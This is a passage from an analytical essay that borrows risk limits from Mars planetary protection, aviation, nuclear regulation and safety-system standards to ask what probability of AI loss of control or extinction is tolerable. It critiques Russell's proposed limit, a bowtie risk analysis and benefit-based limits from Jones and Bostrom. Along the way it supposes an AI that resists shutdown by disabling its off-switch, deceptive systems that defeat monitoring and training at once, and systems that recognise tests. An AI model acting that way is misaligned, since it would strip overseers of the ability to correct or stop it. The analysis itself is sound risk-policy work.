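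Turning a total into a limit per spacecraft requires a forecast of the number of spacecraft. According to the critique, COSPAR's 1964 limits implied 555 lander launches in about a decade, but only about 17 orbiters and flybys. Since every lander needs a craft to carry it to Mars, the two numbers should have been about equal. With 30 of each, the limit for organisms aboard a lander could have been about 2 in 1,000, some twenty times looser, while the limit on accidental impacts should have been slightly stricter.

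A shared budget also depends on everyone keeping to it. *Planetary Contamination II*, an analysis of Soviet and American practice, argued that if Soviet craft had already carried microbes to Mars, stricter American rules would make missions much more expensive without much reducing the chance of contamination. It compared the problem to fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests.

Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, defended the standards against this argument and against other critics, who thought that microbes were very unlikely to escape from a spacecraft and then reproduce. They would not treat a combined risk of, say, 1 in 100 as zero when the stakes were so high. If nothing else limited its growth, a single microbe that reproduced once a month could make Martian soil as densely populated with microbes as Earth's in less than a decade. They therefore placed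 the burden of proof on anyone who wanted looser standards. But sterilisation could also prevent scientists from collecting data. Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, weighed that expected loss against the expected loss from contamination and suggested that the requirements might be too strict.

### Why COSPAR gave up the budget

The budget failed because nobody could estimate the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates varied by a factor of 10 billion. Even after the Viking landers sent back measurements, an American scientific committee chose its values for different regions of Mars subjectively. In 1982, NASA proposed instead sorting missions into categories by destination and type, each with its own requirements, and COSPAR accepted this approach in 1984. Under the rules that followed, a Mars lander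 could carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, or about 30 if it was looking for life.

A spore limit is a surrogate limit that engineers can check by taking samples, but it still depends on an unknown probability. To keep the chance of contamination below 1 in 10,000 with 300,000 spores aboard, each spore's chance of surviving the trip, getting out of the spacecraft and growing must be below about 1 in 3 billion. The National Academies point out that choosing a level of cleanliness implicitly assumes a value for the probability of growth.

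COSPAR has also dropped the shared period. It now protects Mars for 50 years from each launch, so the total contamination risk across missions has no fixed limit.

COSPAR still uses probabilities for icy moons such as Europa, which may have oceans under their ice. It sets the period of exploration there at 1,000 years from the start of this century. Doran et al. (2024), in *New COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy*, proposed that an orbiter must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, over 1,000 years, of accidentally bringing a single living microbe to ice at −28°C or warmer. No known organism from Earth can reproduce below that temperature. This requirement therefore covers the chance that a microbe reaches a place where it might grow, and nobody has to estimate the chance that it grows.

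A chance of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 years averages 1 in 10 million per year, which is stricter than most nuclear limits. But the limit applies to each mission separately, so a hundred orbiters that just met it would together have a 1% chance of delivering a microbe, ten times the old total limit for Mars.

### Failures per hour and failures on demand

Emergency equipment needs a different unit, because it spends most of its life waiting. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of reliability and defines each in two ways. Zamalloa-Chion gives the upper limits:

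| Level | Used at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Used more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. Equipment needed once a year that fails one time in 1,000 causes about as many accidents as equipment that runs continuously and fails dangerously once per 10 million hours.

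A rarely used shutdown mechanism for an AI system should be measured by its probability of failure on demand. Suppose operators need it once every ten years and it fails once in 1,000 uses. The system will escape shutdown once every 10,000 years on average. A monitor that checks every action an AI system takes is in constant use, so failures per hour is a better unit for it.

Rarely used equipment can also break without anyone noticing. MIRI gives the example of a spare tyre, which may be flat for months before the driver needs it. The chance of failure on demand therefore depends on how often people test the equipment. Aviation has a rule for this too. If a hidden fault leaves an aircraft one further failure away from an accident, the chance that the hidden fault is already present should not exceed 1 in 1,000. In an example from the FAA, a hidden fault develops at a rate of 4 in a million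 per hour and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. Its probability reaches 4 in 1,000, so the design breaks the rule even though the two faults together have a probability of one in a billion. Checking every 250 hours would bring the hidden fault within the limit.

Frequent testing would help less with an AI system that resists shutdown. A puncture does not also flatten the spare tyre, but an AI system that operators want to stop may have disabled the shutdown mechanism. Drills with a cooperative system would provide little evidence about whether the mechanism would work on one that resists.

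### What the units would count for AI

| Unit | Counterpart for AI | Borrowed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-hour | One AI system running for one hour | 1 in a billion for each failure condition |
| Launch | One release of a model | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties |
| Period of exploration | All AI development up to a stated date | 1 in 1,000 in total |
| Demand | One attempt to shut a system down | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

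The aviation limit would be far too loose for AI. If a million AI systems ran all year and failed independently, a limit of one in a billion per hour would allow about nine losses of control a year from each failure condition. Hours are also a poor measure of what an AI system does. Faster chips could let the same model do twice as much in an hour, which might double its hourly hazard.

Each release is a decision by a particular company at a particular time, so a regulator counting risk per release knows whom to ask for an estimate and when. Counting this way would miss models that escape or are stolen before release, just as the launch rules miss a dead spacecraft falling out of orbit. The launch limit of 0.0001 expected casualties would also be too strict for an event that killed everyone. With eight billion people at risk, it corresponds to a probability of 1 in 80 trillion per release,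 which no developer could demonstrate.

A limit on failures per shutdown attempt covers only the last step before loss of control, so the yearly risk also depends on how often operators have to attempt a shutdown. If they had to shut down misbehaving systems 1,000 times a year, a mechanism that failed one time in 1,000 would fail about once a year.

The Mars budget is the closest match, because it covered an irreversible event and set one limit for everyone combined. An AI budget of 1 in 1,000 over 50 years would average 1 in 50,000 per year for the whole world, before it was divided among developers. It would need a forecast of how many systems people will build and an estimate of the risk from each, and both were hard to produce for Mars. It would also need an end date. The Mars period could end once scientists had finished searching for life, because contamination would then matter less,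 but losing control of AI would matter for as long as people use AI.

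## Stuart Russell's limit: one in 100 million per year for the whole world

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed limiting the risk that AI causes human extinction to between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. In December 2025 he told Damian Whitworth that if people accept a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million at a nuclear plant, the limit for extinction must be stricter (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*).

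He used the looser of those two figures at least twice more that month. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the range people would accept was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he asked AI companies to prove that the yearly risk "of extinction or loss of control" is below 1 in 100 million.

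Extinction and loss of control are different events, and it also isn't quite settled whether the limit applies to each product or to the whole world. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, Russell told a conference in Munich in January 2026 that he wanted each developer to show, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control is below a fixed threshold. If 100 products each only just met a limit of 1 in 100 million per year, the total for the world would be 1 in a million per year. Russell compares his limit with the risk from asteroids, which threaten everyone at once, so it makes most sense as a limit for the whole world, shared by all products.

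### The meltdown figure

One in ten million is much stricter than the official limits on meltdowns. The American working limit for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In the international comparison that Zamalloa-Chion reproduces, Japan has the same limit, while Russia, France, Finland and Canada use 1 in 100,000. The comparison lists one in ten million as the Russian and French limit on large releases of radioactivity, not on core damage.

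Russell seems to have had in mind what the best reactors achieve. On the podcast he gave one in a million as the meltdown risk that people have decided to live with, and one in ten million as what engineers can reach "in some cases". In Munich he again used one in a million. In the interview with Whitworth, he therefore treated an engineering achievement as if it were the limit of public tolerance. Making the American limit 10 to 100 times stricter, the same factor Russell uses, would put the limit on extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year, a thousand times looser than his.

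Russell's extinction figure is 10 to 100 times lower than the meltdown figure, but the meltdown figure applies to one reactor and the extinction figure to the whole world. If each of the world's 440 reactors had a 1 in 10 million chance of melting down each year, there would be a meltdown somewhere about once in 23,000 years. Extinction at 1 in 100 million per year would be 4,400 times rarer than that, and at 1 in a billion it would be 44,000 times rarer.

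### What scaling by deaths would require

Extinction would kill about eight billion people. Under strict scaling by expected deaths, an accident that kills a million times as many people has to be a million times rarer. The calculation needs a death toll for a meltdown, and 10,000 is a reasonable figure for a very bad one. (Russell says Chernobyl may have killed tens of thousands indirectly.)

| Nuclear risk that people tolerate | Expected deaths per year | Extinction limit with the same expected deaths |
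|---|---|---|
| One reactor at 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 1 in 8 trillion |
| 440 reactors at 1 in 10 million each | 0.44 | 1 in 18 billion |
| 440 reactors at 1 in 100,000 each | 44 | 1 in 180 million |
| 440 reactors at 1 in 10,000 each | 440 | 1 in 18 million |

The third row uses the American limit on large early releases and gives a result close to Russell's figure. Scaling from his own meltdown figure for the whole fleet gives a limit 180 times stricter than 1 in 100 million. The last row is too generous, because most core damage accidents would kill far fewer than 10,000 people. At 100 deaths per accident, every limit in the table would be 100 times stricter.

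Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, concluded from established policy on radiation hazards that a physics experiment's risk of destroying the Earth should be no more than about 1 in a million billion per year. That is ten million times stricter than Russell's limit, even though Kent's calculation places no value on future generations. Counting future lives, or giving extra weight to very large disasters, would make it stricter still.

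Kent was responding to physicists who had studied whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, could create a form of matter that would consume the planet. One group calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". Kent replied that the figure still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Russell's limit would permit a 2 in 100 million chance of catastrophe every two years.

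### Reasons for a looser limit

Russell justifies his limit by comparing it with the natural risk of extinction. On the podcast, after he and the host had considered figures as low as one in a trillion, he pointed out that an asteroid could end humanity anyway. He put that risk at between 1 in 500 million and 1 in a billion per year, and settled on 1 in 100 million, which lies between the asteroid risk and the meltdown risk at the best reactors. Reducing AI risk far below the natural risk would do little to lengthen humanity's expected future. At 1 in 100 million per year, the chance that AI would cause extinction within a million years is about 1%.

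The background risk of extinction from asteroids is hard to estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for large asteroid impacts. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* gives 1 in 5,000 per century, or 1 in 500,000 per year, for an asteroid a kilometre wide. An asteroid of that size might destroy civilisation but would probably leave survivors. If one such impact in 200 killed everyone, the yearly risk of extinction would be 1 in 100 million.

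It is also unclear why AI should be allowed to match the background risk, since nobody chose to live with asteroids. The American safety goals let a nuclear plant add only 0.1% to the everyday risks its neighbours already face. Applying the same share to an asteroid risk of one in a billion per year would give a limit of one in a trillion per year. Russell's limit would instead let AI add ten times the asteroid risk, making the combined risk eleven times as large as the asteroid risk alone.

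A better defence of his number, I think it is fair to say on the nuclear precedents, looks at each person separately.

At 1 in 100 million per year, each person's chance of dying from AI loss of control is a hundred times below the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable for people living near a nuclear plant. If only individual risk matters, the limit doesn't need to be scaled by the number of people who would die together. But this approach counts extinction as eight billion separate deaths. It leaves out the loss of everyone who might have lived later and the fact that no one would be left to recover.

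Once future generations count, strict scaling makes the stakes so large that almost any activity with an imaginable path to extinction would break the limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection to strict scaling, usually called "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss overrides every other consideration. It replies that the estimated probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That is a good reason not to ignore AI risk, but it doesn't settle how low the limit should be. Russell's limit may also be looser than strict scaling implies because AI could bring great benefits, which some authors weigh directly.

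### From extinction to loss of control

Dividing a limit on extinction by the chance of extinction given loss of control turns it into a limit on irrecoverable loss of control, just as nuclear regulators get from deaths to releases:

| Chance of extinction given loss of control | Limit if extinction is held to 1 in 100 million | Limit if extinction is held to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |
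| 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

Nobody has data on this chance. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. In that case, he wrote, "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. His statement includes no probability. A limit derived from extinction alone would exclude a loss of control that killed seven billion people but left survivors.

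The chance that loss of control leads to extinction also depends on the period counted. Suppose that after people lost control, the risk of extinction were 0.1% per year. About 10% of such cases would end in extinction within a century and 63% within a thousand years. The permitted frequency of loss of control would then be about 1 in 10 million per year if we count extinctions within a century, and about 1 in 63 million per year if we count those within a thousand years. Since people would never regain control, there is no natural date at which to stop counting.

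This is one reason to treat permanent loss of control as the harm to be limited, without dividing by anything. Russell's comparison with gorillas gives another. He says they "have no say in whether they continue to exist" because humans are more intelligent. Gorillas are not extinct, but people in their position would have lost something important even if the AI systems treated them well.

Someone could argue that loss of control and extinction should have different limits, because a comfortable life without control is much better than extinction. If a loss of control that people survive is a tenth as bad as extinction, and extinction follows in one case in 100, then the average loss of control is 11% as bad as extinction (1% plus a tenth of the remaining 99%). The limit would then be about 1 in 11 million per year. Counting only the chance of extinction would give a limit of 1 in a million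 per year, so placing even a modest value on human control makes the limit about eleven times stricter.

### A bowtie analysis of loss of control

A risk assessment from June 2026 estimates the probability of loss of control directly, using a bowtie diagram, a method that engineers apply to oil rigs and chemical plants. The accident is the knot in the middle, with the threats that could cause it on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers along each path. The analysts chose six threats, including deceptive AI systems and sabotaged off-switches, and gave each two or three barriers.

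They multiplied the chance of each threat by the chance that every barrier against it fails. For deceptive systems, the starting chance was 20%, and the three barriers (training systems to accept correction, monitoring them, and better alignment techniques) had failure chances of 60%, 50% and 45%:

20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%

The six paths add up to about 12%. The analysts then ran 1,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from a range around the central values. The median probability of losing control by 2070 was 12.8%, and 90% of the simulations gave a probability between 11.3% and 14.4%.

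That interval is much too narrow to reflect what anyone knows about the subject. The simulation draws each input separately, so a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. When the analysts moved just the six starting chances together from the bottom to the top of their ranges, the result rose from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the interval. One expert survey they drew on ranged from 10% to 80%. Many of the inputs were also the analysts' own inferences, and they often note in the appendix that there was "no direct quote" to support a value.

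Multiplying the barriers' failure chances assumes that the barriers fail independently. A deceptive AI system could plausibly defeat monitoring and training at once, because it would behave well under both. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual failure chances allow, the estimate for the deceptive-system path would rise from 2.7% to 9%, and the total for all six paths from 12% to about 38%. The analysts acknowledge that correlated failures could make their estimate too low.

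A probability of 12.8%, spread evenly over the 44 years to 2070, is a hazard rate of about 0.3% per year, roughly 310,000 times Russell's limit. If only one loss of control in 100 led to extinction, the limit on loss of control would be 1 in a million per year, and the estimated rate would still be about 3,100 times that limit.

The comparison needs correcting because the event in the middle of this bowtie can be recoverable. Some of the barriers on the right, such as a global emergency shutdown, would restore control after people had lost it. The two consequences closest to irrecoverable loss of control are a permanent lock-in of non-human values and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Using the analysts' central values, the event leads to the first 39% of the time and the second 23% of the time, so their probabilities by 2070 are about 5% and 3%. Each is roughly 0.1% per year,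 or 100,000 times Russell's limit.

The analysts compare 12.8% with a benchmark of one in a million, which they attribute to American and Canadian government departments, but they don't match the periods. Their estimate is about 2,900 times too high if the benchmark is a yearly limit, which would permit 44 in a million over 44 years, and 128,000 times too high if it covers the whole period. American environmental regulators use one in a million for a person's lifetime risk from air pollutants, as Zamalloa-Chion's list shows, so the longer period is probably closer to the benchmark's usual meaning, although the harm is very different.

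Their severity score is more misleading. They report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if people lose control, and take this as a sign that the barriers on the right work well. But their formula already multiplies the score by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central values give a score of about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together.

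### Estimates from AI developers

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He was supporting a colleague who had resigned in protest at the risks AI companies were taking. According to Axios, Hubinger also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

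A 10% chance over ten years is a hazard rate of about 1.05% per year, or about a million times Russell's limit. The estimate is for extinction, so it can be compared directly with the limit, although it might include deaths from people misusing AI as well as from loss of control. Axios notes that within AI companies such a figure can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology".

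Other estimates often lack a time period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Over ten years that would be 2.9% per year, and over fifty years 0.6%. Missing time periods also explain why Russell has given such different figures for how far the risk exceeds his limits. In Munich he said that a risk of one in ten was 10 million times too high, which is right only if the whole risk falls in a single year. He told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Measured against his two limits, those factors fit a risk of 0.1% per year, or about 10% over a century.

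| Estimate | Average per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bowtie analysis: 12.8% chance of losing control by 2070 | 0.3% | 310,000 |
| Hubinger: over 10% chance of extinction in a decade | Over 1% | Over 1 million |
| Amodei: 25% chance of things going very badly, if over 50 years | 0.6% | 580,000 |

These averages are calculated with a constant hazard, but most people who worry about AI expect the danger to rise with its abilities. So a low figure for this year would be compatible with all three estimates.

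### Whether anyone could show a risk this small

The most obvious objection to Russell's limit is that no developer could demonstrate compliance. Experience can't do it, since ruling out a higher rate would take about 300 million years without an event. That leaves theoretical arguments, and Ord and colleagues explain why these struggle with very small probabilities. A calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance has a second part:

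chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic.

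AI makes the second part, the risk from a flawed argument, larger. Suppose a developer's safety argument has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, but the yearly risk would be 1% if it were. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes 1 in 100,000 per year, a thousand times Russell's limit, however low the risk calculated in the argument.

Ord and colleagues suggest using several independent arguments. If two such arguments each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, both would be flawed one time in a million, and the contribution would fall to 1 in 100 million, exactly at the limit. The limit is therefore reachable in principle, but independence is difficult to achieve. Two arguments that both rely on watching how a system behaves in tests would fail together if the system could recognise a test.

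Russell accepts that today's developers cannot provide the proof. In his testimony he called it "very difficult" to put a percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he says that companies must prove their systems safe, but that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. He would still keep the requirement. Nuclear operators have to analyse their components, backups and procedures mathematically, and he thinks companies that cannot do the same are in effect claiming that humanity "has no right to protect itself from us".

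In practice, the rule would prohibit building systems capable of causing extinction until somebody found a way to analyse them, though Russell says it would not ban anything. That prohibition is close to the ban on superintelligence that he and hundreds of others called for in October 2025. Supporters of such a ban may see the strict number as a clear condition for lifting it, but it will hardly persuade opponents, since it leads to the same result.

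Zamalloa-Chion raises a different worry, that a strict limit will lead to invented estimates. He doesn't want "clever arguments from AI labs" that the risk is one in ten billion, or regulations that require "fake low probabilities". He would put caution ahead of precise estimates and require developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

Two past cases give him some support. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded 3 in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a figure in the scientists' report. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high. In the collider debate, one group of physicists at first described a "comfortable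 margin of error" when their weakest bound allowed a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

Kent proposes agreeing on the acceptable risk well before an experiment and involving experts with no stake in the result. This would stop a developer from setting the limit to fit its own risk estimate, but the developer could still adjust the estimate to meet the limit. Dropping numbers altogether is also a problem, because a duty to reduce risk as far as practicable does not by itself rule out a system whose risk is still 1% per year after every practicable measure. British regulators avoid this by combining the duty with an upper limit on risk.

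Rough estimates may also be unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points to the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. They had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. A rough estimate is much more useful for showing that a system exceeds Russell's limit than for showing that it complies. If an estimate of 1% per year is 10,000 times too high, the true risk is one in a million per year, which is still 100 times the limit. If an estimate of one in a billion per year is 10,000 times too low, the true risk is one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the limit.

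## Limits derived from the expected benefits of AI

Russell's limit does not account for AI's potential benefits. Some economists and philosophers derive limits from those benefits, treating a risk as tolerable as long as going ahead is better than waiting or abstaining. Their limits range from about 1% to 97%.

The unit is one irreversible decision, such as whether to launch the first superintelligent system, so the limit is a probability, not a rate. Developers can't each use the full limit. If the first launch succeeded and cured ageing, for example, a second company's launch would add little benefit, so its tolerable risk would be close to zero. If ten companies each took an independent 1% risk, the combined risk would be nearly 10%, for benefits that a single success could have provided.

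### When to stop waiting

The simplest model counts only whether humanity survives. Until somebody deploys superintelligence, other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics cause extinction at a rate of δ per year. Deployment at time T causes extinction with probability p(T), and otherwise ends those dangers for good. The chance of surviving both is:

S(T) = exp(−δT) × (1 − p(T))

Suppose safety research reduces p at a constant proportional rate r. One more year of waiting then lowers the deployment risk by about r × p. It costs about δ × (1 − p), the chance that some other disaster strikes a world in which deployment would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when:

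p = δ/(δ + r)

With a background risk of 0.1% per year and a deployment risk that falls by 10% a year (r = 0.105), the limit on deployment risk is 0.9%. If the deployment risk started at 20%, it would take 29 years to fall to that limit, and the background risk over those years would total nearly 3%. The total chance of extinction would be just under 4%, compared with 20% for deploying immediately.

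| Background risk per year | Deployment risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1.4% |

Nobody knows either input to within a factor of ten, so the model can produce almost any limit in the table. If safety research made no progress, the formula would allow any risk short of certain extinction, because a constant background risk eventually kills everyone. That result depends on the background risk never falling. If the background risk started at 0.1% per year and halved every 50 years, it would add up to only 7% over all future time, and deploying at a risk above 7% would be worse than never deploying.

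A government that cares mainly about its own survival would accept more risk. If it put its chance of being destroyed in a war at 1% per year, its limit would be 9%, about nine times the limit for humanity. This creates a problem for safety researchers who publish their methods, because a technique that cut the deployment risk from 12% to 6% could persuade such a government to deploy when everyone else would still be better off waiting.

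### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. American agencies' usual figures put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6) and gains 10%. At a 2% annual risk, the cost would be 12%, and people should not start using AI.

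A year of life becomes worth more to people as they get richer, and in the model they should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more dollar if γ is 1, and quarters it if γ is 2. At γ = 1, each doubling adds the same amount of well-being, so people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, there is a ceiling on the well-being that consumption can provide, so people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

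Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the moment of adoption. The cut-off is the risk at which adopting AI is exactly as good as never adopting it:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the cut-off, but longer lives raise it a great deal because they are "in the same units" as the risk. The model discounts the future by 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A 75% chance of this better future is worth as much as the certainty of the present one, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%, without counting any extra consumption.

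Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that tasks machines still can't do will delay the large economic gains, while powerful AI could do serious damage sooner, for instance by helping someone hack a virology laboratory. If the fall in mortality came 20 years after adoption, the 25% in the last paragraph would drop to about 18%.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much to spend on making AI safer if people are going to build it regardless. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In the paper's main example, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations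 with varied inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of them it was zero because the risk was small or too hard to reduce.

Like the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, this calculation sets no upper limit on risk. The 0.67% is the risk that remains when more spending stops being worthwhile. In a February 2026 talk, Jones said it was easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $100 billion, on safety. He also pointed out that AI companies "do not internalize the risks to all of us", so a company doing this kind of calculation for itself would accept too much risk and spend too little.

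### Longer lives for people already alive

Bostrom (2026) derives much higher limits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people who are alive today. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. An average person has roughly 40 years left, but if superintelligence could hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If p is the risk of extinction, launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

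A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also lets people wait while safety improves. His equations give a limit with the same structure as the survival model:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is yearly mortality before the launch, 1 in 40, and m₁ is yearly mortality after a successful one, 1 in 1,400. If risk falls by 10% a year, the limit is about 19%, compared with 0.9% in the survival model at the same rate of progress. The limits differ because the background risk here is ordinary death, at 2.5% a year, while the survival model used extinction, at 0.1% a year.

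Bostrom varies this calculation by discounting the future at 3% per year, assuming life after a successful launch is twice as good, and letting additional years lose some of their value. The last adjustment is mild, since under it a person who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. With all three changes, and a system that starts at a risk of 50% or more, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to about 21%, or about 4% if the risk halves each year.

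He also expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% per year for the first few months and 25% per year for the year after that. A system with an initial risk of 20% should wait 1.3 years before deployment, by which time its risk would be about 10%. He therefore advises developing superintelligence quickly and pausing briefly before deploying it.

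The limit differs greatly from person to person. Under the formula above, someone with ten years to live should accept a risk of up to 48%, and someone with sixty years should accept up to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But there is only one launch, so everyone faces the same risk regardless of their own limit.

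### Future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to consider only living people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which Bostrom's earlier work treated as the main reason to avoid it. Bostrom calls the paper a partial analysis and leaves future generations for later work. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that its stance is the correct one. Häggström does not think this excuses the omission, because authors choose what to publish first and policymakers may act on it.

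Counting future people usually lowers the limit. If the goal is humanity's survival, ordinary deaths no longer count as a reason to hurry, and the limit falls from 19% back to 0.9%. Jones's cut-off likewise approaches zero when AI brings only wealth and future lives count nearly as much as present ones. When AI also halves mortality, though, the cut-off rises above 90%, because every future generation would live longer too.

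That second result depends heavily on Jones's assumption of a constant birth rate, under which lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies at most a 50% risk. Both examples also assume that people can get longer lives only by taking the gamble now. If later generations could develop the same medicine more safely, the reason to hurry would be to help the people who would die before then.

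### Benefits that could come later

Comparing AI adoption only with never adopting it overstates the acceptable risk, because it ignores the option of waiting. In the case where longer lives alone justify a 25% risk, suppose the actual risk is 20% and falling by 10% a year. Adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but waiting ten years would cut the risk to 7% and be about 12% better than adopting now, by the same measure of value. With the option of waiting, the limit on acceptable risk for adopting now falls from 25% to about 4%.

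Other sources of longer life lower the limit too. If ordinary medicine halved mortality before the launch, Bostrom's 19% would become about 10%. If medicine achieved everything he expects of superintelligence, the limit would be zero, unless AI also made life better. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses and safety progress. A correction in August 2025 showed that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing is the best choice.

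Bostrom replies that real pauses may go badly. Development could move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. These are reasons to doubt that the risk would fall by 10% a year during a pause, but they do not make the risk at launch more acceptable in itself. If a badly run pause made AI more dangerous over time, the argument for launching early would be that the alternatives are even worse.

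### Consent

A surgical patient can refuse the operation. Häggström thinks that requiring the same consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would get it. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but neither does Bostrom, who extrapolates the value of a 1,400-year life from choices about much shorter ones.

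A defender of Bostrom could answer that waiting also harms people who never agreed to it. At 170,000 deaths a day, each year of delay means about 62 million deaths that a successful launch might have prevented, and a majority vote would let the young and healthy decide for the dying. This harm is real, but it justifies giving the dying more say in a common decision rather than letting a company decide for people who, unlike astronauts, never volunteered.

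### Survival without control

These models set limits on the probability of extinction, or treat every failure as extinction. Irrecoverable loss of control could leave people alive, and Bostrom thinks the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence might therefore be as high as 100%. That follows only if the survivors also live much longer than they would have otherwise. If their remaining life expectancy stayed at 40 years, launching a superintelligence that was certain to be misaligned would be no better than never launching one, even if it killed nobody.

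Suppose life after losing control is worth a fraction w of life after a successful launch. Each loss of control then costs 1 − w of what an extinction costs, and the 19% limit becomes 19%/(1 − w):

| Life after loss of control | w | Limit on loss of control |
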